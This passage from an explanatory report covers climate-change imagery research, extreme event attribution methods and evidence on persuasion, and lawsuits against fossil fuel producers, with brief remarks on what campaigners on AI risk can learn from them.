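5. Show impacts that are local but serious.
6. Be very careful with pictures of protests.
7. Understand the audience.

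Survey respondents understood the polar bear picture best, and people who understood a picture also tended to say they would share it or change their behaviour. But the discussion groups mostly reacted to the polar bear with boredom and irritation. One person who did feel sorry for the bears said, "I might donate for the polar bear thingy, but not for global warming." A photograph of children celebrating their school's solar panels produced the most positive feelings in the survey, but the groups thought it looked staged.

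The two methods probably capture different situations. Someone scrolling past a news story reacts quickly, as in the survey, and can see at once from a bear what the story is about. Someone who thinks about the picture for ten minutes may notice they have seen it hundreds of times. The groups were also small, and most of the Berlin participants were students.

A photograph showing a human face could move viewers and still be poorly understood. The groups were moved by a photograph of a man up to his chest in a flood in Pakistan, but in the survey it ranked only 17th of 24 for how well people understood it. Photographs of floods in Germany and the United States, shown to viewers in those countries, ranked third and fourth. A distressed person holds the viewer's attention, but without a caption the picture could show almost any flood.

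News organisations took up the advice. *How our Climate Visuals project is helping The Guardian rethink the images* (Smith, 2019) describes a workshop that Climate Outreach ran in 2019 for more than 20 people from the *Guardian*. The newspaper then published new guidelines. Its head of photography, Fiona Shields, wrote that pictures of polar bears could seem "remote and abstract", and the newspaper planned to use fewer of them and more of people. Climate Outreach says that the BBC has also deliberately moved away from polar bear pictures. Even the communications director of the charity Polar Bears International welcomed more pictures of heatwaves, droughts and floods, in *The Polar Bear as a Climate Icon* (Nielsen, 2023).

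Research only partly explains the change. Kristin Laidre, an ecologist at the University of Washington, told Grist that editors no longer needed a polar bear when they could show Manhattan under wildfire smoke. Twenty years earlier, they had few such pictures.

### A test on 350,000 Facebook users

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking people about pictures. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) instead measured how many people clicked on Facebook adverts with different pictures and wording. The researchers worked with the British branch of Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement, which was planning public talks in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. In the week before each talk, Facebook users within 30 kilometres saw one of several adverts, chosen at random, with a link to find out about the talk. The adverts showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people,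 and the wording either urged people not to stand by or politely asked for their support. The trial reached more than 350,000 users.

In the trial, messages that urged people to act worked better than messages that asked them to, and pictures of floods worked better than pictures of protests or diverse groups. Urging combined with flood pictures worked best. In focus groups beforehand, people had said they would prefer the polite request. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) sensibly concludes that campaigners should test messages in real conditions, because people are poor judges of what will move them.

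The flood picture's success and the weaker result for protests both fit the Climate Visuals findings. The trial is less encouraging for campaigners who hoped that pictures of diverse people would bring in newcomers. In an interview, *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026), Shreedhar suggests that a polite request beside a flood sounds wrong, so people stop believing in the emergency. But polite requests also did worse beside the other pictures, so a mismatch with the flood can't be the whole explanation.

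The effects were small in absolute terms. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on "Tell don't ask"* that even the best advert drew clicks from only about 2% of viewers in Birmingham and around 1.5% in the other two cities. The best combination varied by city. Cardiff responded least although its flood risk is higher, perhaps because residents don't know about the risk or don't connect it with climate change.

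Clicking also takes almost no effort. The researchers couldn't tell how many people went on to attend a talk, and some may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm a low opinion of the movement. The result is compatible with O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's conclusion that alarming pictures attract attention without producing commitment. It shows that a picture of a flood with a blunt instruction is a good way to get attention on Facebook, which campaigners need.

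### The costs of human faces

A photographer who replaces the polar bear with a person has to decide how to show that person. O'Neill describes an analysis that sorted flood pictures into those of people getting on with their lives, which could make the flood look bearable, and those of victims waiting for help. Aid agencies have long faced criticism for using the second kind. Corner and colleagues suggest printing people's own words with photographs of them so that they appear as more than victims. The Constructive Institute's *TOOLBOX #3* advises editors to work with photographers who live in the communities they show.

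Consent is harder to deal with. Someone whose house has just been destroyed may be in no state to refuse a photograph, or may agree to one without imagining that campaigners will use it for ten years. Climate Visuals acknowledges substantial gaps in knowledge about the ethics of photography. An AI-generated picture of a victim would avoid the problem of consent but lack the authenticity that Corner and colleagues' discussion groups cared about most. Climate Outreach argues that such pictures can only be illustrations, and notes that Amnesty International posted some and then deleted them.

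Pictures of local victims can also reassure people. In Corner and colleagues' research, pictures of disasters in Western countries made climate change feel more immediate, but viewers thought those countries would recover.

Pictures of people may eventually lose their effect, as pictures of polar bears did. Derocher told Grist that he was already losing interest in disaster pictures, and asked how many he had to see in a week to understand that fires and heavy rain were symptoms of the same thing. Sunters expected to tire of any animal that replaced the polar bear.

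### What a photograph requires

All these pictures needed something visible that had already happened or was happening. Born cites the resulting problem that by the time campaigners can photograph the effects of climate change, their warning comes too late to prevent them. SeaLegacy tried to get around this by using a dying bear to represent bears that would die later, and the caption turned a forecast into a claim about one animal.

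Warming causes damage gradually and most of it is still to come, so climate campaigners could wait for better pictures. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk may not get that chance. A photograph of a data centre shows even less of the danger than one of a smoking chimney. To use a picture of a present AI harm as a warning of catastrophe, they would have to explain in words why the same causal process could lead to something much worse, and say that it has not done so yet.

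## Linking one heatwave to emissions: extreme event attribution

Climate scientists used to say they couldn't tell whether warming had caused a particular flood or heatwave, just as nobody could tell whether it had starved the bear on Somerset Island. Since 2004 they have used extreme event attribution to estimate how much human-caused warming changed the likelihood or intensity of a single weather event, and for a heatwave they can now do this within days. These estimates persuade some people that warming affects the weather, but in experiments they have hardly increased support for climate policy.

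### From cause to odds

In January 2003, the Thames flooded to within about 30 centimetres of Myles Allen's kitchen door. Allen, a climate physicist at the University of Oxford, heard a spokesperson for Britain's weather service say on the radio that warming might make such floods more frequent, but that nobody could attribute this one to past emissions. In *Liability for climate change*, subtitled "Will it ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate?", Allen (2003) asked whether such attribution would always be impossible or was only impossible for now.

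The weather service's caution was reasonable, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, repeated it four years later. The IPCC (2007) called it "difficult, if not impossible" to determine whether a single extreme event had a specific cause, and gave two reasons. First, several factors usually combine to produce an extreme. The European summer of 2003 was so hot partly because persistent high pressure kept the skies clear, and partly because the soil was dry, so more of the sun's energy heated the land instead of evaporating water. Second, extremes also happen in an unchanging climate.

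Allen's solution was to ask about odds, as epidemiologists do. A doctor can say how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, but can't prove that it caused a particular patient's case, because people who never smoked also get the disease.

The summer of 2003, probably Europe's hottest in at least five centuries, was the first test of extreme event attribution. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) estimated how much human influence had raised the risk of such a heatwave. They called whether it had caused the heatwave in any simple sense "an ill-posed question", since almost any such event might have occurred by chance. They set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–90 average for summer temperature across much of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, which only the summer of 2003 had passed since records began in 1851. They compared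 climate simulations that included human influence with simulations that included only natural factors, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. They concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer passing that threshold. Their best estimate was that the risk had quadrupled.

This result was coarser than the paper's title suggests, because it concerned the average of a whole summer over a very large area, whereas people died in particular cities on particular days. The IPCC also pointed out that Stott and colleagues had assumed that warming raised average temperatures without making summers more variable, although there was some evidence that European summers had become more variable. Allen (2018), in *Statement of Resource Person*, described the simulations as "repurposed". In a study he dated to 2011, his group first ran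 large sets of simulations specifically to compare the actual climate with the one that might have been, and this became the standard approach.

### How a study works

Researchers first define the event as a number, such as the highest three-day average temperature of the year over one country. The definition they choose affects the result. A single afternoon in one city usually looks rarer than a hot month across a region, even when both belong to the same heatwave. Droughts are harder to define because researchers can measure the lack of rain, the dryness of the soil or the dryness of the air.

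They then estimate p₁, the probability of such an event in any one year of today's climate. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists that specialises in rapid studies, did this for 19 July 2022, when Britain passed 40°C for the first time. Tandon (2024), in *Q&A*, reports the group's estimate that Britain would reach that day's temperature only about once in 1,000 years, even in today's climate. Thermometer records don't go back 1,000 years, so researchers fit a curve to the hottest days of the years they have and extend it to rarer heat.

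The next step is to estimate p₀, the probability of an equally extreme event in the counterfactual climate, the one that would exist without human emissions. Researchers can get one estimate from observations. If the fitted curve has shifted as the world has warmed, they can shift it back to where it would have stood before industrialisation. But they can't tell from the records alone what caused a trend, since a growing city, for example, can also warm a weather station. They therefore run climate models many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times without the gases that people have added, and count how often each set of simulations passes the threshold. Before using a model, they check that it reproduces the extremes observed in the region. Finally, they combine the models and observations into one estimate with an uncertainty range.

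They can report the comparison in either of two ways:

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p₀ / p₁

In an invented example, a heatwave has a 1 in 50 chance of occurring in any year now (p₁ = 0.02) and would have had a 1 in 500 chance without warming (p₀ = 0.002). The risk ratio is 0.02 / 0.002 = 10, so warming has made the heatwave ten times as likely. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.9. Stott and colleagues' estimate of a fourfold increase in risk for the summer of 2003 corresponds to a fraction of 0.75.

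### What the 0.9 means

The invented heatwave would occur about 100 times in 5,000 years of today's climate and about 10 times in 5,000 years without warming. Warming therefore accounts for 90 of every 100 such heatwaves. The 0.9 describes those 100 as a group, and nobody can tell whether a particular heatwave is one of the 90 or one of the 10.

We can say there is a 90% chance that this heatwave would not have happened without warming only if warming adds heatwaves and never prevents one that would otherwise have occurred. But the atmosphere is chaotic, so a world without emissions would have had different weather on almost every date, and its ten heatwaves would have come in other years. A more careful wording, from a University of Oxford slide, is that if human influence doubles the risk of a flood, and the flood occurs, human influence is "to blame" for half the risk.

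The 0.9 also doesn't mean that warming supplied 90% of the heat. Very hot days are rare, so a small rise in the average temperature can multiply the number that pass a high threshold. Without warming, a heatwave that reached 40°C might still have reached 38°C. Many studies therefore also estimate the change in temperature, which is easier to picture than the change in odds. When South Sudan had a week of temperatures up to 40°C in February 2025, World Weather Attribution estimated that the maximum would have been 36°C without climate change.

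It also does not mean that warming caused 90% of the damage. Researchers studying Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, put the fraction of attributable risk for its rainfall at about three-quarters. They multiplied this by total damages of about $90 billion and attributed $67 billion to climate change. Tandon reports the objection that this method treats an event just below the threshold as harmless. A slightly weaker Harvey would still have flooded thousands of homes. Some of these researchers later warned that the fraction is generally unsuitable for calculating how much of a particular event's damage warming caused. The same warning applies to deaths. A study that directly modelled heat deaths in London in the summer of 2003 attributed only about a fifth of them to climate change.

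### One heatwave, two answers

Estimates of changed odds usually have wide ranges because extreme events are rare and the records are short. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of 2 to 10 around the fourfold increase for 2003, or a fraction of attributable risk between 0.5 and 0.9. *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales* (Pall, Aina and colleagues, 2011) found a nine in ten chance that emissions had raised the risk of the autumn 2000 floods by over 20%, and a two in three chance that they had raised it by over 90%. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* points out that news headlines often leave out such ranges.

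Estimates from different methods can differ by much more than this. In June 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke some local records by more than 6°C. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had made it at least 150 times more likely. Nicholas Leach, a climate scientist at Oxford, and colleagues later put the figure at eight times.

World Weather Attribution tried to estimate how often such heat would occur under any weather pattern, which was hard because the temperatures lay so far outside previous experience. In a case like that, Leach told Tandon, a statistical model may put the probability at zero both with and without warming, which makes the ratio between the two meaningless. His team instead used a weather forecasting model and started some runs only three days before the peak, so that they reproduced the actual weather pattern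 over the region. The team then changed the background climate in the model and estimated that warming had added 1.3°C to the heat from that pattern.

Leach's method is related to the "storyline" approach, in which researchers take the weather pattern as given and ask how much worse warming made it. Its supporters say that the older approach often misses a real effect because climate models simulate winds and pressure systems badly. Critics reply that storyline studies can find an effect where there is none. Many scientists now use both. The ratios of 150 and 8 estimated for the 2021 heatwave correspond to fractions of attributable risk of 0.99 and 0.88, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Campaigners could have said on either estimate that warming had made the heatwave much more likely, which was a safer claim than the less stable "150 times".

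### World Weather Attribution and the race with the news

Journals take months or years to publish a study, and by then reporters have moved on to other disasters. To avoid this delay, World Weather Attribution began work during a Paris heatwave in summer 2015. It uses one standard method, which other scientists have reviewed, and posts each result on its website days or weeks after the event. In June 2026 it analysed a European heatwave before it ended, according to Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026).

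World Weather Attribution's *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution* describes the attribution itself as only one of eight steps, the first of which is deciding which events to study. For 2025 the group listed 157 extreme events that passed a threshold of harm, such as more than 100 deaths, more than a million people affected or an official declaration of disaster. Floods and heatwaves accounted for 49 each, and the rest were storms, wildfires, droughts and cold spells. The group studied 22 of the events in depth. Daily Sabah's *Extreme weather in 2025 intensified by climate change* reports that climate change had made 17 of those 22 more likely or more severe, while the results for the other five, all extreme rainfall, were inconclusive.

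The group found that warming had worsened 17 of the 22 events it studied, or 77%, but that share may not hold for all of the year's disasters. The group didn't choose the 22 events at random, and nobody knows what it would have found for the other 135. A larger count by the news site Carbon Brief has the same problem. It found that climate change had worsened about three-quarters of all the extremes that scientists had studied, but scientists have studied heatwaves more than any other kind of extreme, and an effect is easiest to find in heatwaves.

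The group also publishes results of little use to campaigners. In 2021, during a food crisis in Madagascar that many people blamed on climate change, it found that the main causes were poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed farming, and that climate change had played "no more than a small part".

Critics object that the results reach the public before other scientists have checked them. The group answers that reviewers have approved the method and that its members often write up the studies for journals later. This partly answers the objection, but reviewers who approve a method can't check whether the researchers in a particular study drew sensible boundaries around the event or were right to discard a model.

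Working quickly can lead to errors. In September 2018, another team estimated the effect of climate change on Hurricane Florence before the storm had reached North Carolina. The researchers later compared their forecast with what happened. They still found some effect, but acknowledged that they had overestimated it because of problems in the simulations without climate change. Kevin Trenberth, an American climate scientist, called the original study "a bit of a disaster".

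### The National Academies report of 2026

On 15 July 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution*, an assessment of the whole field by 14 authors led by the climate scientist James Hurrell. It updates a 2016 report. It reports the most confidence in studies of extreme heat, extreme cold and heavy rainfall over large areas, because changes in these extremes follow fairly directly from a warmer atmosphere. It reports the least confidence in studies of thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global climate models to simulate.

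Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires came in between, and press accounts of these differ. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* lists the intensity of tropical storms and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. Eos, a science news magazine, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and specific wildfires. These accounts are compatible, because scientists can be sure that warming brings more of the hot, dry weather in which fires spread without being able to say how much it contributed to one fire, which also depended on a spark and on how much brush had built up. According to VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, which summarises the report, confidence about specific events lagged behind general understanding for every type of extreme. Campaigners can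 therefore link a specific heatwave to emissions with more confidence than they can a specific hurricane.

The committee also had less confidence in results for many poorer countries, where weather records are short or patchy and models perform worse. World Weather Attribution met this problem when it studied a 2022 drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and found no clear effect of climate change on rainfall. Friederike Otto, one of the group's founders, said that the data might be poor, the researchers might have measured the wrong thing, or there might be no effect, and they could not tell which. A finding of "no clear effect" in the Sahel is therefore much weaker evidence of no effect than the same finding in France would be. People who did little to cause climate change can have a strong moral claim but lack strong statistical evidence that it harmed them.

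The committee recommended periodic peer review of the groups that produce rapid studies, so that reviewers could catch persistent errors without delaying each study until interest had faded. It also wanted researchers to agree on best practices and to apply several methods to the same event, which would show early when an answer depends on the method, as it did in 2021.

### Does attribution persuade people?

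*Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) tested messages about the heatwave that covered much of the United States in July 2023. Some of the 3,902 American participants read that climate change had made the heatwave at least five times more likely, while others read the same fact in different words. A control group read about cheetahs. The most effective wording, "at least 400% more likely", raised by 6 percentage points the share of people who thought that climate change had made the heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely.

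Support for government action on heatwaves rose slightly after people were told that a heatwave once expected every five years would now come at least once a year, but not after the "five times" message. The once-a-year wording may suit campaigners better, but only two of the six messages raised support, so the result needs to be replicated.

*Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment that the same team then ran with 10,813 adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four groups read a short paragraph about the dangers of heatwaves and floods. It ended with the statement that, according to scientists, climate change had made either heatwaves or floods in 2023 at least "3 times" or "200%" more likely, two ways of expressing the same increase. Two other groups read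 either the paragraph without that statement or the text about cheetahs.

Before reading anything, 65% of participants thought that climate change had made extreme weather in 2023 a lot or extremely more likely. The four messages raised that share by 4.5 to 6.1 points. Percentages had no clear advantage this time, and a message about floods also changed beliefs about heatwaves. The effects were weakest in India, where 82% held the belief at the start. The paragraph that left out climate change raised belief nearly half as much as the best messages, so some of the gain came from the subject alone.

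The messages had much smaller effects on worry and policy support than on belief. Three of them increased worry, by 0.06 of a standard deviation at most. Only the two heatwave messages increased support for government action, by 0.03 of a standard deviation, and British participants accounted for most of that. Only 3.2% of participants clicked a link to World Weather Attribution's website, and none of the messages made them more likely to. The researchers reasonably point out that they wrote the messages to change beliefs about the weather, not to win support for a policy. The belief question was also almost the same as the sentence people had just read, so the gain in belief partly shows that they had understood the sentence and were willing to repeat it.

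A much larger survey gives a more hopeful impression. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population affected by extreme weather over the past few decades. People who believed that climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country were more likely to support climate policies. For five of the seven types of event, support did not detectably differ with a country's exposure. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both differences disappeared in further checks.

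Exposure may matter more than this suggests. Cologna and colleagues knew which country people lived in but not whether a flood had reached their street, and almost everyone had lived through a heatwave, so there were few unexposed people to compare them with. Still, disasters don't seem to increase support for climate policy unless people connect them with climate change.

It is harder to establish whether making that connection leads people to support a policy. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that people who already favour climate policies may be more inclined to blame climate change for a storm. Political views could also lead people to hold both opinions. The researchers controlled for those views, but a few survey questions measure them only roughly.

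The three-country experiment can't settle this, because it changed belief so little. Suppose the link is entirely causal, and raising belief by one standard deviation raises policy support by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure). The best messages raised belief by 0.14 standard deviations, so support should have risen by about 0.03 (0.14 × 0.2), which is what the heatwave messages achieved. The small effect on support is compatible with a real causal link. It also shows how little a campaign can expect from one sentence about one summer, especially where most people already accept the point. Attribution may help campaigners more in court, where lawyers combine it with source attribution, which estimates how much of the change one emitter caused.

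### An event, a record and a trusted model

An attribution study needs an event. Even the researchers who tried to assess Hurricane Florence before landfall had a storm approaching the coast. A study also needs a record of past events long enough to show how unusual this one is, which the Sahel lacked. And it needs a model of the climate without emissions that people trust, because nobody can observe that climate.

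Scientists trust climate models for heat because the physics is well understood and researchers can test the models against more than a century of measurements. The models are still disputed politically. When the National Academies committee first met, Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called its work "institutionalized stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation", and Eos reports that pressure from opponents led two people to leave the project. *Trump threatens National Academies with debarment* (Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes how, a few days after the committee's report came out, President Trump ordered an investigation over what he called "climate fraud" that could cut the Academies off from federal grants. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The National Academy of Sciences endorses the impossible* (2026), revived the old argument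 that nobody can definitively attribute a single event. Allen did have lawsuits in mind from the start, but that doesn't affect whether the estimates are right.

Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk have none of the three things. No such catastrophe has happened, so they have no event to explain and no record of earlier ones from which to estimate p₁. Experts also disagree about how a loss of control would come about, so any model of it would include disputed assumptions. Attribution is more promising for present AI harms. A researcher could use police and bank records from before chatbots to estimate how many frauds would happen now if criminals did not have AI, then compare that estimate with the actual number. Systematic figures on AI-enabled fraud are scarce, as Bengio and colleagues found, so somebody would have to start collecting them. The resulting fraction of attributable risk would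 apply to fraud and not to a loss of human control.

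## Frontline communities and the companies they sue

An attribution study can estimate how much emissions raised the odds of a heatwave, but it doesn't show whose emissions they were. Anyone who wants a company to pay for the damage has to show both. An Alaskan village, a Peruvian mountain guide and a Colorado city have each sued. None has yet won any money, though in 2025 a German court accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe part of the cost of protecting a house on another continent.

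### "Let people speak for themselves"

Campaigners use the term frontline community for people who suffer the effects of climate change early or severely. The framing grew out of the American environmental justice movement. In 1982 residents of Warren County, a poor and mostly Black county in North Carolina, lay down in the road to stop lorries carrying toxic soil to a new landfill. The state built the landfill anyway. Five years later, a report by the United Church of Christ found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste sites in the United States better than income did.

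The movement also objected that large, mostly white environmental organisations were speaking for the people who lived beside the waste. A national summit in 1991 adopted 17 principles, including a demand that affected people take part in decisions as equal partners. Activists who met in Jemez, New Mexico, in 1996 put it more simply: "Let people speak for themselves." An international coalition that met in Bali in 2002 applied these ideas to climate change in the Bali Principles.

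People on the front line often know things that outsiders don't, as Leo Ikakhik did about the polar bears of Nunavut. They also have moral standing, but that doesn't make them right about which policy would help. They don't all want the same policy, either. Some Alaska Native communities are losing their coast to warming, while others depend on oil revenue.

It is less clear that the framing wins over anyone else. Micah English and Joshua Kalla (2021) described six progressive policies to Americans, including the Green New Deal, in terms of race, class, both or neither. Describing a policy in terms of race lowered support for it, while the class framing generally worked best. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2020) varied the policy's content instead, and found that Americans supported climate measures more when the package included reforms such as affordable housing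 or a higher minimum wage. The effect was particularly strong among people of colour. Neither experiment tested what happens when an audience hears directly from a frontline community, but they suggest that, in the United States at least, a campaign gains more by offering people something they need than by presenting a climate policy as racial justice.

### Kivalina and the problem of tracing

A court won't hear a complaint that the world is getting warmer. A lawsuit needs someone who has suffered a particular harm or is about to, someone who allegedly caused it, and a remedy, which in these cases is a sum of money. A campaign that can meet those demands has the named victim and the identifiable culprit that climate campaigns usually lack. (Young people have sued governments too, and island states have gone to the World Court, but the three cases here are against companies.)

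Kivalina is an Inupiat village of about 400 people on a narrow barrier island in north-west Alaska. Sea ice used to shield the shore from autumn storms, but it now forms later in the year, and the waves are wearing the island away. In 2008 the village sued ExxonMobil and about two dozen other oil, coal and electricity companies for the cost of moving, which the government estimated at $95 million to $400 million.

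The village's lawsuit failed despite a strong moral claim and a visible loss. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009, partly because she thought politicians should decide who pays for global warming. She also found that the village could not trace its erosion to the companies it sued, because greenhouse gases from countless sources mix in the atmosphere. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012 for a different reason. The US Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the Clean Air Act, which lets a federal agency regulate greenhouse gases, had replaced the judge-made federal law under which states had sued power companies to make them cut emissions. The appeals court held that this ruled out claims for money too. The case never reached a trial on what had happened to Kivalina's ice.

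Richard Heede, an American researcher, had meanwhile been working on how to trace emissions to individual producers. For a 2014 paper, he went through the production records of 90 large fossil fuel and cement producers, now known as the carbon majors, as far back as 1854. He calculated the carbon dioxide released by burning the coal, oil and gas each had sold, leaving out fuel that ended up in products such as plastics and asphalt, and added emissions from cement-making, gas flares and leaks. He traced 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to these producers. Half of the emissions he traced had occurred since 1986.

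The ozone treaty succeeded partly because only a few companies made the chemicals. Heede's list gave climate campaigners something similar, but it has 90 entries, and many of them are states or state-owned companies that a foreign court can't easily reach. The largest emitter in the current version of the data is the Soviet Union, which can't be sued because it no longer exists.

### A Peruvian guide against a German power company

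Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he said that about 50,000 people live in the area that a large flood would hit. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German electricity company, on the grounds that its emissions had helped to melt the glacier and so raised the risk. He asked RWE to pay towards making the lake safer, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial emissions. Paul Hastings, a law firm, traces the figure for that share to Heede's 2014 paper. It began at 0.47%, and CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the cost of the works at about €3.5 million, so the claim came to roughly

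0.0047 × €3,500,000 ≈ €16,500.

The estimate of RWE's share later fell to 0.38%, which would reduce the sum to about €13,300. That was too little to justify almost ten years of litigation, which Lliuya couldn't have afforded on his own. Germanwatch, an environmental group, handled the publicity, and its *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) states that a German foundation paid for his lawyers and experts. RWE (2025) called the case an attempt by campaign groups to create a precedent. It was, and Lliuya said the case "was never just about me", but it was also a dispute about a real house.

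The first court, in Essen, dismissed the case in 2016 because there were too many emitters to trace the effects to any one of them. The appeal court in Hamm arranged a site visit to Peru in 2022, heard experts for two days in March 2025 and ruled against Lliuya on 28 May 2025. The court's experts put the chance that a flood from the lake would reach the house within 30 years at about 1%. The water would be a few centimetres deep and too slow to damage the structure, according to the court's press release, which EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) translates. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, gives a maximum depth of 20 centimetres. Lliuya's own expert argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake and raised the probability to 10% or even 20%. The judges preferred an assessment of local conditions to this general "climate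 factor".

The judges were much more favourable to Lliuya on the law. They said that a large emitter may have to help prevent a threatened harm, and that if it refuses for good, a court can order it to pay a share of the costs in proportion to its emissions, even before anyone has spent the money. The distance between Germany and Peru did not bar the claim. LSE reports that the court rejected RWE's argument that its emissions were a drop in the ocean, and accepted that one emitter among many can be sued. According to Paul Hastings, the court also held that operating lawfully was not a defence for RWE.

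Germanwatch called the ruling groundbreaking, while RWE announced that the attempt to set a precedent had failed. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains more exactly that the claim was valid in law if the alleged facts were true, but the evidence showed that one of them wasn't. RWE is right that the court never had to decide whether the company's emissions had contributed to the danger at Huaraz. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Court Affirms Legal Responsibility of Polluters in Climate Case* notes that the judges treated the carbon majors data as a legitimate way to work out a company's share. That will help the next plaintiff, who will still have to prove the danger and its cause.

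### Removing one company from the climate

Lliuya's lawyers divided the cost according to share of emissions. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated how much each producer's emissions had affected particular heatwaves. The study took all 226 heatwaves that an international disaster database lists for 2000–2023 and discarded 13 that failed its statistical checks. It analysed the other 213 with the same kind of method that World Weather Attribution uses. Warming had made every one hotter, by between 0.3°C and 2.9°C, and more likely.

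They then did source attribution for 180 carbon majors, whose products account for 57% of all human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850. They ran a simplified climate model with everyone's emissions, then reran it for each company without that company's carbon dioxide and methane. They counted the difference in global temperature as the company's contribution. Of about 1.30°C of warming by 2023, they traced 0.67°C to the carbon majors, and half of that to the 14 largest.

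Finally, they worked out how much each company had raised the probability P of a heatwave hotter than some threshold. The effect of removing a company depends on how warm the world already is, so they calculated it in two ways. Let G be the actual warming, g the company's part of it, and G₀ the warming that would remain without any of the 180:

taking one company out: P(G) − P(G − g)

adding one company back: P(G₀ + g) − P(G₀)

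The average of the two is the probability the company added, Pₑ. They compared this with p₀, the probability before industrialisation:

company's ratio = 1 + Pₑ / p₀

The former Soviet Union's emissions alone made 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Emissions from Elgaugol, a coal company and the smallest emitter in the data, did the same for 16. Quilcaille and colleagues call such heatwaves virtually impossible without human influence and conclude that even a small carbon major's emissions were enough to make them possible.

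An invented example shows how a small company can cross that threshold. Suppose a heatwave had a one in a billion chance of occurring in any year before industrialisation (p₀ = 10⁻⁹) and now has a 1 in 100 chance. A company that added 1 in 100,000 (Pₑ = 10⁻⁵) accounts for a thousandth of today's probability. But its ratio is 1 + 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁹, or about 10,000, because p₀ is so small. With that company's contribution alone, the heatwave would still occur only about once in 100,000 years. A good defence lawyer would therefore object that "made possible" overstates the company's role, and the objection would be fair.

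These ratios are also very uncertain. The central estimate is 55 of the 213 heatwaves made at least 10,000 times more likely by climate change as a whole, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 158 heatwaves. Contributions in degrees are less dramatic and easier to defend. Each of the 14 largest producers contributed a median of between 0.01°C and 0.09°C to a heatwave. Together, the 180 producers were responsible for about half of the extra heat.

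### From degrees to dollars

A court that awards damages needs a figure in money, and Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated one in their 2025 paper, *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*. They removed companies from a climate model one at a time, then estimated how much cooler each region's hottest days would have been and how much faster its economy would have grown. They put the losses from extreme heat caused by 111 carbon majors at about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, and attributed between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of that to Chevron. The damage from extreme heat fell disproportionately on tropical regions that had done least to cause it.

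The upper figure for Chevron is more than four times the lower one, and the step from heat to lost income is probably the weakest in the calculation. Quilcaille and colleagues, whose analysis stopped at temperature, warn that the damage from a heatwave also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, and does not rise in proportion to the hazard. The estimates also cover the income of whole regions, so somebody like Lliuya would still have to show harm to a single house.

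### Boulder at the Supreme Court

The Kivalina decision left American plaintiffs with state law. The city of Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, under Colorado law for a share of the cost of wildfires, droughts, heat and floods. The city and county say the companies knew their products were dangerous and concealed it. Boulder is an affluent university city, not a typical frontline community, but it has budgets and repair bills, which courts find easier to deal with than moral standing.

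KUNC's *Boulder’s climate case gets its most consequential audience yet* (2026) reports that the case spent more than eight years in lower courts without reaching a trial. The US Supreme Court heard it on 5 October 2026 and had not yet decided it that month. CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026) says a ruling is expected before next summer.

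The justices are deciding whether state courts may hear such claims. The companies say federal law governs pollution that crosses state borders. Since Kivalina lost under federal law, a win for the companies would leave such plaintiffs with almost no legal recourse. Boulder's lawyer replied that someone in California who releases a computer virus can be liable under Colorado law for the damage it does in Colorado. According to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedent" on the companies' side, while Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to those against tobacco and opioid companies.

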